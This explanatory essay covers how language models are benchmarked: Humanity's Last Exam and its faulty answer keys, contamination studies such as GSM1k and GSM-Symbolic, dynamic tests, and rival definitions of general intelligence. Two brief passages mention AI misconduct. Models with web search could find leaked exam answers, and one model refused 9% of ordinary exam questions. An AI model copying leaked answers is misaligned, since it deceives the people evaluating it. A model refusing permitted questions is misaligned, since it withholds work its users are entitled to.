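# Static Knowledge Tests, Dynamic Evaluation and the Measurement of Progress Toward General Intelligence in Language Models

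## What static knowledge tests are and what dynamic tests change

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It lets people compare one system with another, and newer systems with older ones. The best-known benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look like school exams. They have a few hundred or a few thousand questions, each with one accepted answer. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and many readers take them as a record of progress.

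Most of these examinations are static knowledge tests. Every model gets the same questions, which are marked against the same answers, and a model can answer largely from what it learned from the very large body of text it was trained on. Critics doubt that rising scores on such tests show progress toward general intelligence, roughly the ability to cope with a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Many of them favor dynamic evaluation, which covers tests whose questions, difficulty, situation or answers are not fixed in advance.

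### From questions to a score

Testers call each question an item and the list of accepted answers the answer key. The tester gives the model one item at a time, compares the reply with the key and records it as right or wrong. The score is the percentage right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* presents the results of one such test as a grid, with a row for each of 19 models and a column for each of 1,792 items. So far 39% of the cells are filled, each with a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The average of a row is that model's score, and the average of a column shows how hard that item is. Two models can have the same score but get quite different items right, which a ranking by score doesn't show.

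The classic example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2020 set of four-option multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. GPQA Diamond is smaller and harder. Specialists wrote its 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a clever outsider would struggle even with a search engine. Blind guessing on either test earns 25% on average, so the useful part of the scale starts at this chance level. A model that scores 40% on GPQA Diamond is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

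Short-answer questions reduce the score expected from guessing to nearly zero, but they are harder to mark because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "0.5" and "1/2". Testers often use a second language model to compare the reply with the answer key.

A benchmark score also depends on whether the model can use tools. In a closed-book run, the model has only the question and what it learned in training. In a tool-assisted run, it may also search the web or execute code, so the score describes the model together with its tools. Both kinds of score often appear under the same benchmark name.

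### The making of Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for models, responded by releasing Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The two organizations and the consortium of HLE contributors give the fullest account of the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*.

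About 41% of HLE is mathematics. The rest ranges from chemistry to classics, and some questions are very narrow. In one, the model must state how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone found on each side of a hummingbird's tail, in the tissue that anchors a tail muscle. In another, it must translate a line of Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone.

To encourage hard questions, the organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500, plus co-authorship for anyone whose question was accepted. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading models. The organizers rejected questions the models answered correctly, and kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this test and went on to reviewers with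 graduate degrees. Two rounds of review cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set. The organizers kept part of the final set private to check whether models do suspiciously better on the public questions.

The public part of *Humanity's Last Exam* reached its final size of 2,500 questions in April 2025. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page for the exam, a last round of pruning removed questions in which outsiders had reported errors and questions that were too easy to look up. To find the second kind, staff picked out questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, then checked each by hand.

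This selection has a large effect on the first scores. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, got 2.7%, but the organizers had already removed the questions that models could answer, so the score does not show near-total ignorance. Multiple-choice items make up 24% of HLE and offer at least five options each, so blind guessing could score at most about 4.8% overall. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (4.6%) all scored below that. The HLE consortium acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design" and warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

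A second effect arises because the organizers chose questions that particular models got wrong. A new model with the same ability but different gaps would score higher, because nobody chose the questions to defeat it. This effect probably explains some of the early rise in HLE scores, though we can't tell how much from the published results.

### From under 10% to 74%

The rise since then is far too large for a rebound to explain. In the launch paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that models would reach 50% by the end of 2025. That November, the post *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025) transcribed Google's figures, which put Gemini 3 Pro at 37.5% without tools. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was later tested with and without tools, and a summary of its model card, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists both scores. The newest figure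 is for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 with the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score is on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Period | Tools | HLE score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | no | 2.7% | HLE consortium |
| o1 | early 2025 | no | 8.0% | HLE consortium |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | no | 25.3% | HLE consortium |
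| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | no | 37.5% | *Gemini 3 model card leaked* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | no | 56.8% | *Humanity’s Last Exam* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | yes | 64.7% | *Humanity’s Last Exam* |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | yes | 74.2% | Anthropic |

The first row reports a closed-book run and the last a tool-assisted one, so the difference between them partly reflects the use of tools. The two Mythos Preview rows suggest that tools added about eight points for that model, which had web search, code execution and a very long working memory. Most of the rise from 2.7% therefore happened without tools. Web access could also let a model find leaked answers, since people discuss HLE questions online. Anthropic blocked sites known to contain such discussions, had another model check the transcripts for leaked answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong.

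Other choices also affect the score. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, refused 9% of HLE's questions and still scored 53%. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, the model got about 58% of the remaining questions right. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports scores with its safeguards switched on, which can pass a biology question to a less capable model, so the 74.2% is the score of the product as customers use it.

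A test is saturated when the top models all score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. MMLU went from hard to saturated in about four years, according to the dates in Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, and GPQA Diamond has since saturated too. The newsletter thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 scored 94% on GPQA Diamond and that Anthropic considers the test saturated. With 198 questions, the sampling error at that level is a little over three points either way, so 94% is hard to distinguish from the 91.9% that Gemini 3 Pro scored some months earlier. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists GPQA Diamond, HLE and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as "legacy" tests on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

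HLE went onto that list before any model had come near 100%, and it is doubtful that an honest model could get there.

### Errors in the answer key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions and concluded that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research. HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answer in full, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. HLE's organizers then reviewed a health-focused subset and found that experts disagreed with the answer key on 18% of items, or 25% under a stricter rule.

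The way HLE was built makes such errors likely. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and models can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The difficulty check removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions pass the check, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% before human review. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism applies to any test whose makers keep only the questions that models get "wrong", and it makes such tests depend heavily on the review that follows.

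Exam questions can have defects other than a wrong answer key. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic revision of the exam, groups defects by whether they occur in the question, the answer or the worked solution. A question can be ambiguous or lack a condition that the solution needs. An answer can be incorrect, incomplete or too vague to mark. A worked solution can contradict itself or apply a rule in a field where the rule does not hold.

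Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of HLE. If between 18% and 29% of those items have wrong answers in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would lose three to five percentage points from these subjects alone, and any errors in other subjects would lower its score further. A score above the resulting ceiling would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the key, since that is the easiest way to match its wrong answers.

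The organizers have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they update as corrections come in, according to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched from the original to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. It found that two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. Most of the questions these two models still miss are therefore knowledge questions.

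### What a score is evidence for

In psychology, a construct is a property that a test's makers want to measure, such as reasoning or general intelligence. Testers cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the answers.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct. It depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same HLE score can be good evidence that a model knows a lot of science but poor evidence that it can do science. The HLE consortium makes a similar distinction. It says a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest autonomous research ability or general intelligence.

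Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test gives the same score, and a perfectly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Long tests tend to be reliable. GPT-5's score of 25.3% on HLE, for example, has a margin of error of only 1.7 points. But a stable average can hide inconsistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across a family. Independent slips on 3% of questions would lower the success rate on four in a row to about 89%, so they could explain much of the drop. The drop still matters to anyone who has to rely on the answers.

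Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out, so its score no longer supports the claim people want to make with it. Any test on the public web can leak into training data this way. The HLE consortium lists models released after HLE separately because their builders had access to the questions.

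### Five ways to make a test dynamic

"Dynamic" covers several quite different changes to the static design.

- Testers can generate items anew. A program writes a fresh arithmetic problem for each run, with other names and numbers, so that a memorized answer is of no use.
- They can refresh items by date, retiring old questions and adding new ones. Artificial Analysis did this in October 2026 with its own knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, from which it dropped saturated and public questions.
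- Items can depend on the test-taker. In the GMAT, an admissions exam for business schools, a run of correct answers brings harder questions.
- The test can be an interactive environment, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer, is of this type, and so is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.
- The answer can be one that nobody has yet. A forecast of next month's inflation rate qualifies, as does an open problem in mathematics.

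These five changes address different problems. New or refreshed questions reduce contamination, and the answer to a question about next month's events cannot have leaked. Matching difficulty to the test-taker delays saturation. An interactive environment changes what the test demands, so it may measure a different construct than a set of written questions does. None of the five guarantees construct validity, since a program that generates endless new arithmetic problems still tests only arithmetic.

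"Dynamic assessment" has an older meaning in psychology and education, dating back to Lev Vygotsky's work in the 1930s and Reuven Feuerstein's later work. An examiner tests a child, gives hints or teaches for a while, then tests again to measure how much the child gained from the help. A language-model test can be dynamic in any of the five ways above without measuring how much the model gains from help.

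## Two ideas of general intelligence and what each counts as progress

A score can show progress toward general intelligence only if we know what general intelligence is, and researchers don't agree on that. Two definitions matter most for arguments about benchmarks. One measures general intelligence by how many human mental abilities a system has, the other by how little training it needs to learn a new skill. A model could improve a lot by one definition and hardly at all by the other.

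The split resembles one the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew in the 1940s between fluid ability (solving new problems with little help from prior learning) and crystallized ability (using knowledge and skills built up over time). In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) summarize evidence that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallized knowledge peaks later and holds up for longer.

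### Ten abilities, ten points each

John Horn and John Carroll later extended Cattell's scheme into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It rests on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores rise and fall together across people. The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains many narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind some examples. The middle level contains a few broad abilities, including fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge. The top level is the statistical general factor. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), people arguing about general intelligence in machines have largely ignored this factor.

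In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) started from this theory. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency at them. They chose ten abilities, gave each 10 points and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI.

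| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
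| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. In one memory question, the model has to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Both models got zero for the whole ability it tests. They also got zero for adaptation, a part of on-the-spot reasoning worth a single point. The example given for adaptation is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to work out the sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

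GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but only one of those points came from general knowledge. Seven came from on-the-spot reasoning, and six each from mathematics and auditory processing. A test of general knowledge alone would have missed nearly all of the change, because GPT-4 already had most of the general knowledge of a well-educated adult. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports a similar result from human-style tests of six generations of Google's Gemini models. Their scores on semantic knowledge were at the ceiling and stayed there even on harder questions.

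The scale also has its maximum at the level of a well-educated adult, so the specialist knowledge that HLE tests earns no extra points. GPT-5 answered about a quarter of HLE correctly, yet it already had 19 of the 20 points for general knowledge and mathematics. The large rise in HLE scores since then could therefore have added at most one point for those two abilities.

The website for *A Definition of AGI* still lists only these two models, and nobody seems to have published a score for a later one. The 57% figure dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

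*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that breadth here means coverage of ten areas, and that a system could cover all ten and still not cope well with conditions unlike those in its training. The paper also argues that taking the list from an existing theory helps because nobody can quietly shorten it to suit a particular model.

### Skill per unit of training

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that adding up skills was the wrong approach altogether. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" skill at any one task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. A high score obtained that way tells us little about how the system would handle a different task. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, using five terms:

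- Skill is the average score on a task after training. It belongs to the finished program, such as a chess player, and Chollet reserves "intelligence" for the system that produced the program.
- Scope is the range of tasks over which we compare systems. Whoever sets the scope also decides how much each task is worth.
- Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts training on the task.
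- Experience is the relevant, new information that the system receives during training.
- Generalization difficulty is how much the test demands beyond what the training examples and the system's starting state supply.

Chollet measures the last three in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Take the shortest program that solves the task well enough. If the system's starting state already supplies a fifth of the information in it, the priors are 0.2. For generalization difficulty, suppose we have the starting state and also the shortest program that handles every training example perfectly. The difficulty is the share of the solution we would still have to write. (Chollet's text calls this the share "explained", but the formula gives the share left unexplained, which is what the argument needs.)

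In a small example from the paper, a system is given two labeled points on a line, −0.75 marked "false" and 0.15 marked "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". That rule mislabels the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The task has some generalization difficulty because the shortest rule that fits the labeled points fails on the test point.

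In simplified form, the measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.

Suppose two systems both solve 80% of some unfamiliar puzzles. Each starts with priors of 0.2, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. The quick system absorbs each training example the first time, for a total experience of 0.3. The slow system needs to see each example ten times, and because the information is still new to it each time, its experience totals 3.0. If the task's value is 1, the quick system scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8, and the slow one scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.0) = 0.125. The numbers are invented, but they show how systems with the same leaderboard score can differ sixfold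 on Chollet's measure.

If a third system also solves 80%, but only because its developer built in the solutions, the generalization difficulty is close to zero, and so is the measured intelligence.

The text a language model learned from counts as either priors or experience, depending on whether we start measuring after training or before it. Both are in the denominator of the formula. Only the relevant part counts, so having read about medieval France does not lower a model's result on a logic puzzle. But nobody knows how to work out which part of such a huge body of text is relevant. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

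### Universal intelligence

Twelve years earlier, Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), had proposed a measure that refers neither to human abilities nor to past training. They reduced dozens of definitions to a single idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent being tested, and μ is an environment, which could be a game or any other situation that responds to actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, up to a maximum of 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about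 a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

On this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that tallies which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Learning inside an environment raises an agent's score, but the formula doesn't include anything that happened before the agent entered that environment. The quick and slow puzzle-solvers would score differently only if the quick one also learned faster in the test environments.

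Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged that this makes a practical test hard to build. The measure is still useful for comparing the other two definitions, because it combines breadth with learning and does not depend on how an agent became capable.

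### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour without thinking. A large team writes down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies make sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply from the person, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far.

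Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of the games is no evidence of that person's skill at chess.

Under the ten-ability definition, a large enough lookup table would count as an AGI, because the score does not depend on how a system finds its answers. Block argues that such a table could in principle cover sights and sounds as well as text. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions to catch memorized answers, but a complete table would contain the rephrased questions too.

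The table scores about zero on Chollet's measure because it contained every answer from the start, which left it nothing to generalize. This fits Block's verdict, since Chollet also attributes the intelligence to the process that made the program.

Legg and Hutter discuss Block's machine and would call it intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. They want machines that work, whether or not they use a gigantic table. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument on other grounds. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its inner workings.

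Block was asking whether a thing can think at all, not how intelligent it is. Nobody could build his complete table, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a table for the public part of HLE needs only 2,500 rows. It would be useless for any question outside the exam, and we want the score to indicate how well a system answers those questions. So even someone who agrees with Legg and Hutter about the complete table has a reason to worry about small ones.

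### The quick learner who has read nothing

The opposite case is a system that has read nothing but masters almost any new task after an example or two. Under the ten-ability definition, it gets no points for general knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics, so it can score at most 70. In practice it would score lower, because it has little stored knowledge to retrieve and some reasoning questions assume general knowledge. It might well score below GPT-5, even though it could gain most of the missing points after some teaching. The total therefore measures what the system can do today and gives little indication of how fast it is improving.

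This learner scores near the top on Chollet's measure because it reaches high skill from very little. It should also do well on universal intelligence, where it can learn as it goes. Legg and Hutter consider a similar case when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They say that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

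I find it hard to accept either extreme as a complete account.

 A table with every answer seems to lack something, and so does a brilliant learner who can't yet do anything useful.

### Objections to both definitions

Carroll's groupings come from tests on people, and they may not fit machines. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination we would not expect in a healthy adult, so its 57 points do not describe a person who is 57% of the way to being well educated. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. The total also depends on how we combine the scores, and multiplying them instead of adding them would give both models zero.

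The choice of abilities is also debatable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five areas, one of which combines sensory and motor abilities. It leaves memory and speed out of its generality score and assesses them separately. Dropping speed, working memory and the two long-term memory abilities from the ten would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 77%.

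Legg and Hutter had a more basic worry about giving human tests to machines. The tests assume that the test-taker isn't just a collection of programs, each written for one type of IQ question, which is a safe assumption about a person but not about a machine. Individual results can still be useful even if they are grouped wrongly. For example, a model that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, however we classify that limitation.

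Chollet's measure has a similar difficulty with priors. To compare people and machines fairly, he wants tests that assume only what humans know from birth. His list of this knowledge comes from a theory called Core Knowledge and covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He admits that psychologists haven't settled the exact list, and a different one would lead to a different test and perhaps a different ranking. He also excludes language from the tests because he treats it as acquired knowledge, so the measure is hard to apply to systems that learn mainly from text.

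Universal intelligence also requires a contestable choice about how much each environment should count. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. Legg and Hutter note that measuring simplicity by program length on a different reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher.

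A hospital choosing software to read scans wants accurate readings and has little reason to care whether the software learned from a thousand scans or a hundred million. Chollet agrees that task performance is the right measure when we only want the task done. Developers can also copy a trained model for millions of users, so slow learning is less of a drawback for them than for a person. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a middle position, doubting that intelligence is only efficient learning but accepting efficient learning as one sign of it.

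This objection is strong when the task is known and stable, but much weaker when the claim is about *general* intelligence. The hospital will eventually buy a new scanner or encounter a new disease, and then it matters how much retraining the software needs.

### What a knowledge test can show

Under the ten-ability definition, a knowledge test directly measures one component, general knowledge, which makes up a tenth of the total. A higher score counts as progress until the model reaches the level of a well-educated adult. If the test also involves mathematics or reasoning, the score reflects those components too, but a single percentage doesn't show which of them improved.

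On Chollet's measure, a knowledge test is at most indirect evidence of intelligence, because it measures skill but not the training behind it. With people, we can often infer something about that training. Nobody is born knowing chess or chemistry, so anyone good at either must have learned it within a human lifetime. According to Cattell's investment hypothesis, people use fluid ability to build up crystallized knowledge, so what they know partly reflects how well they learn.

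We can't assume the same of language models, whose training differs enormously in amount and content. But if two models start with the same priors and train on the same text, the one that answers more questions correctly on material neither has memorized has probably learned more from the same experience. Developers can run that comparison, but readers of a public leaderboard usually can't, because they don't know what each model trained on.

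## The argument that knowledge tests measure recall, premise by premise

The best-known argument against static knowledge tests is that they reward recall. Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) put it strongly in *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*. They say that scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fall sharply when testers reorder the answers, reword the questions or add distracting details. They blame this on the use of fixed question sets, and think better-made ones would have the same problem. ICLR Blogposts' *The Illusion of Mastery* connects the argument to general intelligence, which it defines by the ability to solve an unlimited range of tasks. In numbered premises, the argument is:

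1. Test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data.
2. Models gain points from this.
3. Points gained this way do not carry over to new problems.
4. General intelligence shows itself on new problems.

Therefore, rising scores are weak evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

The premises leave out how large the effect is. If leaked questions account for 2 points of a 60-point rise, all four premises can be true and the rise is still very informative.

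### Premise 1: the questions are in the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by matching text. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that a test shared with the training data, and for GPT-4 it searched for matching strings of 50 characters. Text matching finds pasted copies but misses reworded questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for the questions that such searches miss. They used Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. They converted each test question and training example into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Then they gave the closest matches to another language model, which judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. The search covered all of Olmo 3's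 fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the much larger body of text used earlier in its training.

Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one near-copy, as did 76% of problems in a harder test drawn from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these near-copies. The search also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. The search found nothing for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories.

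"Near-copy" is used broadly here. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does the same job. Programmers write that function all the time, so a large collection of code should be expected to contain it.

Outsiders can't run this search on the leading companies' models. Spiesberger and colleagues expect that larger training sets contain more near-copies, and they warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated just because outsiders can search its training data.

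Testers can get around premise 1 for a while by writing new questions, as was done for HLE, but most of HLE's questions stopped being new when the organizers published them. New expert questions also require reasoning as well as recall. Leading models do worse on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond than on the reasoning half, the opposite of what we would expect if they were mostly recalling facts.

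### Premise 2: models gain points from the copies

A good way to check whether leaked questions raise scores is to write a second test just like the first and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

Scale AI paid people to write the new problems without help from language models. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and has to work out the selling price that would give a $24 profit. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. It also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with big numbers. The remaining 1,205 of the 2,108 problems make up GSM1k.

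The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test, GSM1k, may be slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
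| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The largest loss was eight points, and the strongest models of the time lost almost nothing. With this many questions, chance alone can produce a gap of about two points either way for a model like GPT-4o. The choice of worked examples in the prompt also matters a little. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 3.5 points with one set and 0.5 with another.

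Even models whose scores dropped a lot could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped six points but still solved half of GSM1k, close to the score of a model 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for contamination in the probabilities that models assign to text, which tend to be higher for text from their training data. Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability did tend to drop more on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose published training data contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned the test a very high probability, but their scores dropped little. Math-Shepherd did not assign it an especially high probability, yet its score dropped seven points. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, a program that scores each step of a solution, and this may have leaked the reasoning behind the answers. Having seen the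 test questions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an inflated score.

The strongest models may have lost so little because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models had become good enough at arithmetic that leaked answers no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

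This also limits what we can infer from GSM1k about harder tests. A leaked question only helps a model that would otherwise get it wrong. GPT-4o could solve 93% of GSM8K-style problems unaided, so memorizing all of GSM8K would have raised its score by about seven points at most. If a model can solve only half of a hard exam unaided, memorization could add as many as 50 points.

Some evidence suggests larger effects on harder problems. ICLR Blogposts point to LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new problems, where GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did considerably worse on problems released after their training data ended. Contamination would produce this drop, but so would an increase in the difficulty of the later problems.

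Spiesberger and colleagues avoided this difficulty by contaminating models on purpose. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewritten versions of each question in half of MuSR. For any single question, this matched their estimate of how often near-copies occur naturally. Three small models trained on this mixture scored 13 to 17 points higher on those questions than the same models trained on clean data.

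### Premise 3: the gains do not carry over

Scores on the other half of MuSR, which was absent from the mixture, were also 10 to 11 points higher than with clean data, so the gains carried over to new questions of the same kind. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

It is less clear whether the gains extend to other tests. In a more intensive version of the experiment, Olmo 3 rose from 66% to about 87% on MuSR questions it had not trained on, while its score on another set of mysteries, True Detective, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. But Olmo 3 was barely better than guessing on True Detective to begin with, so that test is poorly suited to detecting improvement. In programming, training on near-copies of MBPP problems did raise the model's score on a different test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

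Good results on GSM1k could still reflect shallow generalization. Its writers imitated GSM8K, so a model trained on thousands of similar problems would do well on both. Comparing scores on two such similar tests can reveal memorized questions, but not heavy training on one type of question. A private test set has the same limitation if it comes from the same writers as the public one.

Another way to test premise 3 is to change a question in a way that shouldn't matter. Reordering the options will expose a model that has memorized that the answer is C. Changing the numbers will expose one that has memorized the result, and adding an irrelevant detail may expose one that has memorized the procedure.

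### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made this approach famous. The team at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. Scores fell more when the numbers changed than when only the names did, although GPT-4o's loss was negligible.

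Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to the problems that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. This cut scores by up to 65%, and even GPT-4o's score fell from about 95% to 63%. They suggested that the models were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

The first result has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with statistics that allow for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant drop. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which the Apple team had not noticed, and this difference explained half of these eight cases. Two models seemed to depend on patterns from training, while others had trouble with arithmetic or with keeping track of what each number referred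 to. All 20 models were small, so the retest is not direct evidence about frontier models.

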